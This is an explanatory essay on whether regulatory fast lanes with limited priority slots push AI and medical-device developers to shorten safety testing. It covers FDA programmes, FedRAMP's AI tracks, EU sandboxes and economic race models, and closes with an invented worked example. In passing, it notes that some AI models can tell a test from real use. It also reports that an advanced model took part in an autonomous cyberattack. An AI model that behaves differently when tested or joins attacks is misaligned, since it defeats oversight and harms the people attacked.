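# Do first-mover regulatory fast lanes push AI developers to cut safety corners?

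## What is a first-mover fast lane, and how could it affect safety?

In many industries, a company needs a regulator's permission before it can sell a product. This applies to drugs, implanted medical devices, nuclear reactors and some AI systems, such as software that reads medical scans. Review can take months or years, during which the product earns nothing. Regulators therefore sometimes offer a fast lane, a route that gives selected applicants an earlier start, a shorter review or lighter requirements than the ordinary route. If the lane has a limited number of places or closes on a set date, each place in it is a priority slot.

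A first-mover reward is any benefit that goes to whoever files or wins approval first and that later applicants do not get in full. It can exist without a fast lane, as with a cash prize for the first company to license a new kind of reactor. A fast lane can also exist without a first-mover reward if it stays open to everyone who qualifies. The safety concern arises mainly when a fast lane also rewards being first, because a developer that wants one of a few priority slots may test less in order to file sooner.

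### What a fast lane gives, and to whom

An earlier place in the queue makes a review start sooner but doesn't necessarily make it shorter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts devices with "breakthrough" status at the top of the queue and adds reviewers where needed. Yet *Breakthrough Devices Program* (2023), the FDA's guidance to companies, warns that these reviews may take longer than those of other devices because novel products raise new scientific questions. A priority review voucher, by contrast, shortens the review itself, with the FDA aiming to decide on a drug in six months instead of ten.

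Protection from later rivals limits competition after approval and doesn't change the review itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress* describes regulatory exclusivity as a period in which the FDA shields an approved drug from competing applications. It lasts seven years for drugs for rare diseases and twelve for biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. A faster review gives a company some extra months of sales, while exclusivity can give it years without a competitor, so the two may influence developers to very different degrees.

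How the regulator allocates places in a fast lane matters at least as much as the benefits they carry. If places go to the first developers to file, each developer has a reason to hurry, and a rival's progress hurts its chances. If everyone who qualifies gets a place, a developer loses nothing when another is admitted, although a closing date or the qualifying criteria can still create pressure to hurry. For example, one of the alternative grounds for breakthrough status is that no approved or cleared alternative exists, which is easier to show before a competitor reaches the market. If an official chooses, the incentive depends on what the official values. A strong safety file might win a place, in which case the fast lane would reward testing.

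### Why regulators help the first applicant

The usual argument for helping pioneers is that later companies benefit from work that pioneers paid for. When a company submits the first product of its kind, nobody has settled which studies the regulator will want or how it will interpret the results. The pioneer works this out with the reviewers, and the next company can follow the precedent.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern's study of high-risk medical devices in the United States, found that pioneers spent 34 percent longer in the approval process than followers, a difference of 7.2 months. An earlier version, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes the design in detail. Stern took 847 devices that were submitted between 1977 and 2007 and approved by the FDA, and sorted them by the FDA's product codes, 249 narrow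 classes such as silicone breast implants or drug-coated stents. Within each code, Stern ranked the devices by submission date and estimated how approval time varied with rank, controlling for medical specialty, year, expedited status and the company's previous approvals. The 34 percent figure compares the first applicant in a code with the first company that filed after the pioneer had won approval and so could see how the pioneer's case had ended. Among later entrants, order made no reliable difference to approval time.

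Drugs show the opposite pattern, so pioneers are not always at a disadvantage. Among the 693 drugs in Stern's comparison set, each later place in the order of entry was associated with an approval time about 2 percent longer. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, had already described how early drugs in a market can get more favourable treatment than later ones. They named regulatory capture, a regulator's partiality towards the firms it oversees, as one possible reason.

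Stern attributes the contrast to the fact that a drug application has well-defined parts, whereas evidence for a device can take many forms and the company often learns what the FDA wants only during the review. Unfamiliar technology mattered little. Some heart devices were first in a new product code even though the FDA had approved the same basic technology years before, and their approvals were still slow. Published criteria had a large effect. After the FDA issued guidance for nine product codes, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent. That estimate rests on few cases, since only 15 of the 64 devices used to calculate it came after the guidance, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

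AI systems probably resemble devices more than drugs in this respect, because regulators and developers have yet to agree on what makes a good safety test. If so, the first applicants in a new AI category would bear a real cost. For devices, Stern estimated that tying up capital during a 7.2-month delay costs at least $6.7 million, about 7 percent of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Firms short of money were also less common among pioneers than among followers. A regulator that wants small companies to go first has some reason to offset the cost. A fast lane that saves a pioneer seven months may only remove its disadvantage relative to later applicants.

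First movers can also be compensated with money instead of speed. The ADVANCE Act, a US nuclear law signed in July 2024, provides for prizes for the first advanced reactors in several categories. According to the Department of Energy's *Newly Signed Bill Will Boost Nuclear Reactor Deployment in the United States* (2024), the prizes would repay everything the nuclear regulator charged these first movers, if Congress supplies the money. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' report on the bill, *Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act of 2023* (2024), says the aim is to help "pave the way for subsequent reactor deployment". A company can collect only once its reactor has a licence and approval to operate, so a hasty application earns nothing by itself. The bill also contained a more worrying kind of incentive. It cut hourly fees from $300 to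 roughly $145 for companies still preparing an application, but only until 30 September 2029, an end date the committee chose partly to get companies to come forward soon.

Stern's study can't show whether the pioneers' extra months were wasted, because it covers only approved devices and Stern deliberately left aside the balance between speed and safety. Some of the delay may have been paperwork and some useful scrutiny.

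### How a slot could lead to harm

An invented case shows the two ways safety could suffer. Suppose a health regulator promises an eight-week review, instead of the usual eight months, to the first three companies that file an AI system for spotting strokes on brain scans. One developer has planned a trial in six hospitals, but when it hears that its rivals are nearly ready, it drops the two with older scanners and files in March instead of July. The system misses strokes on images from older scanners, and neither the smaller trial nor the faster review reveals this before the system is in use.

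This is the developer channel, in which harm arises because the developer shortens its own pre-submission testing in order to submit sooner. Pre-submission testing is the safety and performance work a developer does before it hands its application or model to the reviewer. Now suppose the company instead runs the full trial and reports the poor results in an appendix, but reviewers with eight weeks to decide overlook them. This is the reviewer channel, in which harm arises because the regulator, under time pressure, misses problems it would otherwise have found. Extra reviewers would help here, but in the example with the dropped hospitals they could only notice the gap and send the company back to fill it.

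For the developer channel to do harm, four things have to be true:

1. The slot is worth something to the developer.
2. Filing sooner raises the chance of getting it.
3. The time saved comes out of safety testing.
4. The reviewer does not catch what the developer missed.

Each of them can fail. The reviewer channel requires much less, since a rushed review can let an unsafe product through even if the company skipped no safety work.

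A slot is often plausibly valuable, since months of earlier sales are worth money. The status may also be worth something on its own. *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023), advice from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), says that companies can use breakthrough status to appeal to investors and partners. But a slot is worth little if the queue is short or if the law does not require approval. The lack of a legal requirement is particularly relevant to AI, because many AI products can go on sale without approval.

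Whether filing sooner helps depends on the allocation rule and on what the company has to file. A company can ask the FDA for breakthrough status at any time before it submits the device for approval, and published literature or early laboratory data may be enough to support the request. Developers could race for that status without shortening their clinical trials, because the trials come later. If a slot goes to the first finished application, however, developers are under pressure to complete testing faster.

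The claim that the saved time comes out of safety testing is the most disputed of the four, because a developer in a hurry can also hire more people, drop features or write its application while the trials are still running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that a company that delays a model for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) goes further and argues that the stakes of being first create steady pressure on AI laboratories to treat safety work as friction. Neither measures how much testing is lost to competitive pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) takes that pressure seriously but cautions that its effects have to be established in each setting.

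Some forces also encourage developers to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to businesses, which bear the costs when the model misbehaves. The businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the seller gains by investing in safety, and competition among the businesses generally increases that investment. This is only partly reassuring, because the competition in the paper is between customers, whereas a priority slot makes developers compete with one another, and the paper's model leaves out catastrophic risks. Fear of lawsuits may also encourage safety. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of medical devices that the FDA deregulated, raises the possibility that liability alone gives manufacturers a reason to attend to safety.

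The reviewer may also send the developer back for more evidence. Stern describes how Acorn Cardiovascular believed in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million. Stern presents this as an extreme example of regulatory uncertainty, but it is equally an example of a reviewer refusing to accept thin evidence. A developer that expects such a refusal has little to gain from filing early.

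Reviewers of AI would find this role harder. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers know what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, and outsiders often do not. Testing before release cannot anticipate every way a general-purpose system will fail, and some models can tell a test from real use. A reviewer can see that a hospital is missing from a trial report, but would not notice a missing test for a behaviour that nobody outside the company suspects.

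### What counts as a cut corner

A developer can cut corners by running fewer tests, as in the stroke example, or shorter ones, such as following patients for two weeks when three months would have shown more. It can choose a weaker test design, such as replaying old scans instead of trying the system on a working ward. It can also put off fixing a known problem, as when engineers have seen the system fail on older scanners but schedule the repair for after approval. In this last case the company knowingly goes ahead despite a danger, and this kind of corner-cutting is also the hardest to see from outside.

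A developer can leave some work until after approval without cutting corners. For breakthrough devices, the FDA may accept more uncertainty at approval, let the company collect some data afterwards, and postpone certain factory inspections, normally by no more than twelve months. The device must still meet the legal standard of reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Patients bear some extra risk, but the regulator knows what is missing and has weighed it against the benefit of earlier access, which no one outside the company does when a developer quietly skips the same work.

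For the same reason, a shorter testing period alone proves little. Companies can lose time to misunderstandings, idle gaps between studies and trials that answer the wrong question, none of which protects anyone. The FDA's breakthrough programme for drugs gives developers close guidance from senior regulators while they plan their studies. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, cites a study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* which found that the programme shortened the time to market while safety standards held. Showing that a developer cut a corner requires knowing which tests it dropped or weakened, compared with those it had planned or those similar products went through without a deadline. A developer can also cut corners without shortening the testing period, for example by spending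 the full nine months on a trial too small to find anything.

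## Which fast lanes do AI developers face now?

AI developers face few fast lanes so far, and most cover a particular kind of customer or product. Whether a lane gives developers a reason to hurry depends on what it speeds up, how many places it has, how officials allocate them and what evidence applicants need. The programme that has come closest to offering limited priority slots covers sales to the US government.

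### FedRAMP, a queue for federal customers

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme. On the traditional route, a company finds an agency to sponsor it, hires an outside assessor to examine its service, and waits for FedRAMP's final review. Other agencies can reuse the resulting security file, but each decides for itself whether to accept the risk.

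A place near the front of this queue used to be very valuable because authorisation was so slow. FedRAMP (2025) says the programme was in crisis in late 2024, when final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes close to two. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish only 50 that year. A newcomer that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two or three years.

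FedRAMP governs what federal agencies may use but does not restrict what companies release to the public. OpenAI had sold ChatGPT to the public for years before obtaining an authorisation for it in January 2026. FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies* reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no authorisation of their own but could still reach agencies through authorised cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. A priority slot therefore offered the chance to sell directly to agencies sooner, which is a much smaller benefit than permission to enter a market.

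The review also covers only whether a service keeps government data confidential, intact and available, and leaves agencies to judge how well the product works. A company that rushed its application might neglect access controls or leave known software weaknesses unrepaired, but the rush would give it no reason to skip tests of whether its model gives dangerous advice, because FedRAMP does not require them. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to agencies through its authorised service only weeks after one of its advanced models took part in an autonomous cyberattack.

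### The 2024 framework

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that led FedRAMP to plan a priority lane for emerging technologies, starting with generative AI. FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) covered chat interfaces, tools that write and debug code, and image generators. A prioritised service would move near the front of the queue, but its review would then take about as long as any other. FedRAMP wanted to keep the number of places small so that priority would still mean a shorter wait.

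The draft limited priority to three products per capability but described the limit in two ways. In the summary, priority ended once FedRAMP had prioritised three products, while in the detailed rules it ended once three had won authorisation. Under the first rule, a company has to be among the first three admitted but can then take its time. Under the second, the lane stays open until three companies finish, so a company still preparing its application has to get in before then. A company already in the lane would have little reason to worry about it closing, because FedRAMP intended to let services in process continue on their existing route.

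The evidence requirement was also somewhat loose. FedRAMP intended to evaluate a company for priority after it had prepared its security package, worked with an outside assessor and agreed on a route to authorisation, but it also let companies submit the request form at any point during those steps. If FedRAMP had acted on early forms, a company could have secured priority before anyone had finished testing its service.

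The final version followed in June 2024, after more than 200 public comments. GSA announced in *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) that FedRAMP expected to prioritise up to twelve services at first and would accept requests until 31 August. There were twelve places because the final version added a fourth capability, general-purpose interfaces through which other software can call a model, and kept three places for each, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP finalizes emerging technology prioritization framework*. Companies became eligible after completing a security assessment with an outside assessor. FedRAMP would then rank the qualifying services by a "demand score", based on their current and likely future customers, and announce its first decisions by 30 September.

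These changes removed much of the reward for filing first. The application period worked as a batch window, in which all applications count as filed at the same moment, so a company that applied in late August stood as good a chance as one that applied in July. A company whose assessment was due to end in mid-September still had a reason to compress it to meet the closing date, particularly if it expected rivals to take all three places. The demand score also did not reward careful work, since a service with many customers would outrank a more secure one with few.

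FedRAMP's draft required companies to show their model's performance on a relevant benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. The final version instead accepted a link to a public model card, a document in which the developer describes a model's intended uses and limits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that FedRAMP made the change because benchmarks would quickly go out of date. The benchmarks were meant to confirm that a product had the advertised capability, so dropping them probably reduced safety very little.

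The framework lasted about seven months. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and FedRAMP removed the framework's page from its website on 28 January.

### The August 2025 AI track

A second AI fast lane opened on 18 August 2025, and this time much of the pressure for speed came from the buyers, federal agencies. Six days earlier, the Chief Information Officers Council, made up of the agencies' technology heads, had urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritise AI assistants for government workers. GSA warned that the effort would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

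OpenAI and Anthropic had also just offered agencies their products for $1, but only for a year. A former GSA employee and another person familiar with the matter told FedScoop that the offers gave officials a new reason to move through security reviews quickly. This puts pressure on the reviewer, whereas discussions of fast lanes usually assume that developers rush to get a reward from the regulator.

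The entry criteria from FedRAMP (2025) required a conversational AI service to:

1. offer the features large organisations need, such as single sign-on and different levels of access for different users;
2. keep customer data separate, so that nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission;
3. show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the Chief Information Officers Council;
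4. be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-arranged government contracts;
5. be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x within two months of acceptance.

FedRAMP 20x, a newer route that GSA announced in March 2025, replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks of security measures and does not require an agency sponsor. Prioritised companies also got help from FedRAMP before submitting and support in winning agency customers afterwards. They could submit outside the usual application window. FedRAMP set no closing date and no limit on places, so a company that qualified later would not miss out on a place, though it might lose customers to companies that had qualified earlier.

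The two-month rule favours companies that have already done most of the security work, since few could do it all in two months. But FedRAMP granted priority to companies it expected to meet the standard, before seeing their finished evidence, so a company that had promised too much would have to hurry. A stricter alternative is a completeness gate, where an application gets no place in the queue until it meets a stated standard of evidence.

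In practice, the deadline seems to have been flexible. FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to its priority list on 2 September 2025, and OpenAI planned to complete authorisation at the Low level, for systems where a breach would do limited harm, by early November. A government shutdown stopped FedRAMP from meeting companies between 1 October and mid-November. The service's FedRAMP listing dates its certification to 9 January 2026, more than four months after it joined the priority list. OpenAI kept its place, but the shutdown makes it hard to tell how FedRAMP would have treated a company that was late through its own fault.

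FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025) reported in November that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had become the second company admitted to FedRAMP prioritization. Its service was certified about ten weeks later, on 1 February 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* listing. In December 2025 FedRAMP (2025) told its board that three services had met the AI criteria. The third was probably Google's, since FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing gives a certification date of 21 January.

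FedRAMP assessed these first three services itself, which it had never done before. On the ordinary route, the company pays the assessor, an arrangement that Dudley (2026) described as a conflict of interest in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*. FedRAMP's involvement removed that conflict, but the office that had promised quick AI authorisations now also gathered the evidence for them, so time pressure could affect both the assessment and the authorisation decision. Nothing published about the three cases indicates that FedRAMP missed a problem.

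### A smaller lane inside the new route

AI priority also made a company eligible for a scarcer set of places, in the second pilot of FedRAMP's 20x route. This pilot tested the route at the Moderate level, for systems where a breach would do serious harm. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported a plan for ten authorisations. According to FedRAMP (2026), entry was open only to companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services that had been given priority, and certain tools that help others with compliance.

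The restriction rewarded companies that had applied early. FedRAMP had let anyone enter the first pilot, but only until August 2025, and most companies that missed the first pilot could not compete for the second. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions, twice as many as the team managed to review during the pilot. Their quality ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". Haste may explain some of the confusion, but companies were also working with an unfamiliar format, and FedRAMP did not compare early submissions with later ones.

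FedRAMP gave preparation more weight when it chose participants for the second pilot. It picked three in December 2025 and set aside five days in January 2026 to consider proposals for up to seven more. Each company had to present its planned approach, and FedRAMP praised one of the first three, Confluent, for putting engineering ahead of mere compliance. None of those three was a general AI assistant. A short window can still cause a rush, but a company has less to gain from submitting a thin proposal if it expects judges to compare the substance of each one.

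The limit may also have been looser than it first appeared. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. By November 2026, ChatGPT, the legal software Filevine and a dozen other services had pilot certifications at this level, also 14 in total (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). If these are the same services, every company that submitted a qualifying package eventually received a pilot certification.

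### Where FedRAMP stands now

The 20x route has since opened to everyone. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced rules in June that made the pilot a permanent path. Applications opened on 3 August for Class A, the new entry level, and on 31 August for Classes B and C, which replace Low and Moderate. A company can enter Class A with an existing readiness report or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how the company's security controls worked over a period of time. Once the company has a federal customer, it has twelve months to begin moving to a higher class (FedRAMP, 2026).

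In autumn 2026, Perplexity became the first company with a full Class C certification under the new rules. Nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process by then. Being first brought publicity, but it did not take a place from another company.

A priority slot is now worth much less than in 2024. By September 2025, FedRAMP had cleared the old backlog and cut final reviews on the traditional route to under 30 days. After that, the AI track's most valuable benefit was probably the chance to apply without a sponsor, which any company can now do. FedRAMP cleared the backlog partly by reassigning staff and partly by changing the purpose of the final review. Reviewers had previously tried to eliminate risk, but they began to concentrate on giving agencies the information to judge it. These changes shortened the queue for everyone, which gave developers less reason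 to race, but they also left more of the checking to the agencies.

FedRAMP designed its notification process so that providers of authorised services could make changes without waiting for approval of each one. OpenAI (2026) said in April, on reaching the Moderate level, that it would use this process to keep adding features. A company therefore has to compete for fast authorisation only once per service, even if it releases several new models a year.

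### TEMPO, a lane with lighter requirements

The FDA's pilot for digital health devices, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), lets selected products reach patients before they have the usual authorisation, whereas AI devices in the agency's breakthrough programme must pass a review first. The FDA intends not to enforce certain requirements for TEMPO participants, including authorisation before sale and the rules for experimental devices. This applies when a device is part of care under ACCESS, a Medicare programme that tests new ways of treating chronic disease with technology.

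Becaris Publishing reports that the pilot is open to AI-enabled devices and can take up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, or 40 places at most. Two of the areas cover heart, kidney and metabolic disease, one for early disease and one for established disease. The other two are muscle and joint conditions and behavioural health. Only US-based manufacturers can take part. Their devices must work alongside clinician-supervised treatment, and the FDA excludes any device with the potential for serious risk to patients.

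The FDA chooses among companies that send it a statement of interest, and asks some of them for more information. Med-Tech World's *FDA selects Dexcom as first participant in TEMPO pilot* lists what the FDA considers, including risks to patients, the company's plan for collecting data and how well the device fits the health outcomes that ACCESS measures. A careful plan should therefore help an applicant. Applying early could help too, because the FDA considers statements as they arrive and places are limited. In *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*, whose headline includes "the race for digital health access is on", the law firm McDermott told clients that early applicants could expect follow-up requests from March 2026.

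So far there is little sign that places are running out. The FDA published the details of its digital health pilot in December 2025 and named the first participant, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, in July 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). At that point the FDA was still accepting statements of interest and had set no closing date.

TEMPO also gives a company less reason to cut corners by dropping a trial to enter sooner, because the FDA has openly agreed that the company can collect much of the evidence while patients use the device. Early participants still have an advantage over later ones, since they can start gathering real-world data for a full application while competitors wait. The risk to patients depends mainly on whether the FDA has correctly judged a device to be low-risk and whether the company collects the data it promised.

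### Sandboxes in Europe and the United States

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from ordinary rules. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states. The Act does not specify how many places a sandbox must offer. Small and medium-sized companies based in the EU, or with a branch there, have priority if they meet the entry conditions, and can normally take part for free.

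A company in the sandbox must still meet the Act's safety requirements. The company and the authority agree on a plan for development and testing, and the authority can suspend the work if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others. At the end, the company receives a report on what it did and learned. Bodies that later assess the product must take this report into account, aiming to speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent.

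This sequence gives a company a reason to test, because any time saved comes after supervised work and depends on its results. Small companies also get priority because of their size, so a start-up keeps it even if a rival files first. A popular sandbox could still fill up, which might make companies hurry to apply, but they would be applying to begin supervised testing.

The SANDBOX Act, a bill that US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let an AI company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have a federal regulation waived or modified for two years, with renewals for up to ten years in total. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would manage them. The agency responsible for the regulation would have 90 days to decide. If it didn't respond, the office could presume the agency had no objection.

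The bill doesn't limit how many companies it admits, so it gives them little reason to race one another. Its deadline would instead put pressure on the reviewing agency, which, if overworked, might let a risky waiver through because it ran out of time. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Frontier models have no licensing queue

None of these programmes controls the US release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, comes closest to creating a pre-release review. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in a draft. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence.

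The order therefore works differently from a fast lane. A developer that takes part may have to wait to release its model, while one that declines can release immediately. Taking part saves no time, so developers have little reason to compete for it unless it brings another benefit, such as easier access to government contracts. The cut from 90 days to 30 matters more for the quality of the government's checks, since its testers have at most a third of the time the draft would have given them.

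The government completed a framework for this access in August 2026 but has not published it, so outsiders cannot check whether it ranks developers or favours those that come forward early. The White House Accord of September 2026, another agreement on frontier AI, did not create a licensing requirement either.

The United States has not yet adopted a regulatory fast lane for frontier models. A future law might require a licence before release and promise a faster decision to the first few applicants. Existing programmes offer some guidance on how such a lane could work, but they cover cloud security and particular products, so they cannot show how a frontier developer would behave if the release of its main model depended on a priority slot.

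| Programme | What it speeds up | Places | How officials allocate them | Evidence needed to enter | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP emerging-technology framework, final version (2024) | Start of the security review | Up to 12 at first, three per capability | Ranking by demand after an application window | Outside security assessment and a model card | Ended January 2025 |
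| FedRAMP AI track (2025) | Security authorisation, with no agency sponsor | No stated limit | Admission of services that meet five criteria | Ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months | Little advantage left, since 20x is open to all |
| FedRAMP 20x second pilot | Access to the new route at the Moderate level | Three, then up to seven | Comparison of proposals from eligible companies | A plan for showing security, then a full submission | Ended March 2026 |
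| TEMPO | Access to patients before FDA authorisation | Up to 10 manufacturers in each of four areas | FDA selection from statements of interest | Low risk to patients and a plan for collecting data | Open; first participant named July 2026 |
| EU AI sandboxes | Possibly the later assessment of the product | No number in the Act | Entry criteria, with priority for small EU companies | An agreed testing plan; results follow in an exit report | Original deadline for member states was August 2026 |
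| SANDBOX Act | Relief from federal regulations | No limit | Case-by-case decisions by agencies | Description of risks and how the company will manage them | Proposed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; access of up to 30 days before release | No priority slots | Voluntary participation | Access to the model | In force; August framework unpublished |

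## Why would a prize for being first shorten testing?

Economists have studied races for a prize since the late 1970s, and their models suggest how a developer might respond to a priority slot. The standard case is the patent race, in which rivals spend to finish an invention first because the winner takes most or all of the reward. The early models explain why rivals hurry but leave out the quality of what they produce. Later work, mostly about scientists competing to publish, takes quality into account.

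### Spending on speed

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical companies pursuing the same invention. Each decides once how much to invest. The completion date depends partly on luck, but investing more makes an early date more likely. The first company to finish takes the whole prize.

Loury found that each company invests more than would be best for the group. Suppose spending another $1 million raises a company's expected winnings by $1.5 million, $1.2 million of which comes from its rivals. The company profits from the spending, but the group's expected winnings rise by only $300,000. Too many companies also join the race, because a newcomer ignores how much it reduces the others' expected winnings. As more companies join, each invests less, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more of them are trying.

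Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, reworked Loury's model, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz published a similar one that year. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, calls these three the earliest and most influential game-theory models of research competition. In each, a company sets its effort only once and its past work doesn't improve its current chances of winning, so no company can pull ahead before one wins.

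In Loury's model, a company gets faster by spending more, as a developer might by running a trial in twelve hospitals at once instead of six. A prize for being first might then lead companies to overspend on speed without cutting corners on safety.

The size of the prize also matters less than the gap between the payoffs for first and second place. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) gives the loser a positive payoff, because patents are imperfect and a beaten company can often imitate the winner. Fast lanes are similar, because a developer that misses a priority slot can still go through the ordinary review and sell its product some months later.

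### Close races and clear leads

A company in a real race can often respond to what its rivals do. Fudenberg and colleagues studied such races in 1983, and Vickers and Christopher Harris asked how far ahead a company must be before its rival gives up. In their models where luck plays no part, one side usually has such a large advantage that it can act almost as if the other did not exist. The advantage depends partly on how far each company has left to go, but a company that values the prize more or does research more efficiently can also discourage a rival that started level with it.

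A follower who could still win by luck has a reason to keep working. In one of the models in Vickers's thesis, the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. Both players work hard while they are close. Once one leads, effort drops markedly, though neither stops. In another model, the first player to complete a fixed number of stages wins, and effort is highest when the players are close together and near the end. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows, because an extra week of work matters most when it could decide the winner.

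People in laboratory experiments only partly follow this pattern. Zizzo tested the Harris and Vickers model in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty*. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, but this may have reflected a general habit of investing more as they made progress. Leaders invested no more than close followers, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a one-player contest. In a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that average effort was highest when players were tied. The evidence that competition is intense in close races is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ends when one player has a clear lead.

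If the same holds for priority slots, the pressure falls mainly on developers who believe they are roughly tied. A developer six months ahead has time to finish its trial, and one a year behind gains nothing by shortening its own. But developers often can't see each other's progress, so even one with a safe lead may hurry. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes a company that enters a market believing it is first and later learns that a competitor started earlier.

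### Work that improves with time

Economists in effect brought testing into the theory when they modelled work as improving the longer people spend on it. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two researchers who each privately have a breakthrough and decide how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work, but the other researcher may publish first.

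Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, extended this to projects that differ in how much acclaim they could bring. In their model, quality improves with time, but at a slowing rate. A scientist without rivals keeps working until the percentage improvement from a little more time equals the percentage of value lost by waiting. If a month's delay reduces the project's value by 1 percent, the scientist stops when another month would improve the work by only 1 percent. With a rival, each month of waiting also lowers the chance of finishing first, so the scientist stops earlier, when another month would still improve the work by more than 1 percent.

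A prize for being first shortens testing most when the winner gets much more credit than the runner-up, when there is likely to be a rival, and when rivals start at about the same time. Hill and Stein show that the effect disappears if both finishers get equal credit or if there is no competitor. It also fades if start dates are so spread out that an extra month hardly affects who wins.

Promising projects suffer most, because more scientists try to start them. If developers behave similarly, a priority slot would do the most damage in the largest product markets, where several companies are likely to be close to filing.

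Companies can also benefit from moving second, in which case there may be no rush without a prize. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) cites earlier work in which late adopters gain because the product keeps improving, or because they learn from the first company whether the technology is profitable. This may be partly true of medical devices, since Stern found that pioneers spent much longer in review than the companies that followed them. Where companies would otherwise wait, a fast-lane slot of modest value could persuade one to go first without starting a race, but a more valuable slot could start one.

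### A worked example

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a developer that wants a priority slot. The example and its figures are invented.

A developer tests an AI system for m months before filing. The chance that a serious defect remains is 0.4e^(−km), with k = 0.25, so it starts at 40 percent and each month of testing removes about 22 percent of the remaining risk. A defect that reaches users costs the developer L = $100 million in recalls, lawsuits and lost customers. Each month of delay costs c = $2 million in sales.

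A slot would save four months of review, so it is worth S = $8 million. It goes to whoever files first. Filing a month sooner raises the developer's chance of being first by h = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The developer chooses m to make this total as small as possible:

L × 0.4e^(−km) + cm − S(a − hm)

The first term is the expected cost of a defect, the second is the cost of delay, and the third is the expected value of the slot. The constant a sets the developer's starting chance of being first and does not affect the best choice of m.

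Call the remaining defect chance p. Further testing reduces p at a rate of kp per month, which saves the developer kLp. It also costs c in delayed sales and hS in lost chances of getting the slot. Testing is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger than the cost, so the developer stops when kLp = c + hS. Dividing by kL gives the defect chance it accepts:

p = (c + hS) / (kL)

In the numerator, c is the cost of waiting that the developer would face even without rivals. The race adds hS, the part of the slot's value that the developer expects to lose by waiting another month, here $1 million. The denominator combines how quickly testing removes risk with how much a defect costs. The slot raises p from 2/25, or 8 percent, to 3/25, or 12 percent, so the developer files after 4.8 months of testing instead of 6.4.

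| Situation | Months of testing | Chance of a remaining defect |
|---|---|---|
| No slot | 6.4 | 8% |
| Slot saving four months | 4.8 | 12% |
| Same slot, but only an even chance that a rival exists (h = 0.0625) | 5.5 | 10% |
| Slot saving twelve months (S = 24) | 2.8 | 20% |
| No slot, defect costs twice as much (L = 200) | 9.2 | 4% |
| Slot saving four months, defect costs twice as much | 7.6 | 6% |

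The slot has no effect if hS is zero. This happens if the slot is worthless, or if filing sooner doesn't raise the developer's chance of getting it, as when everyone who qualifies gets a place or officials draw lots. The value of h is also zero for a developer that is certain to win or certain to lose.

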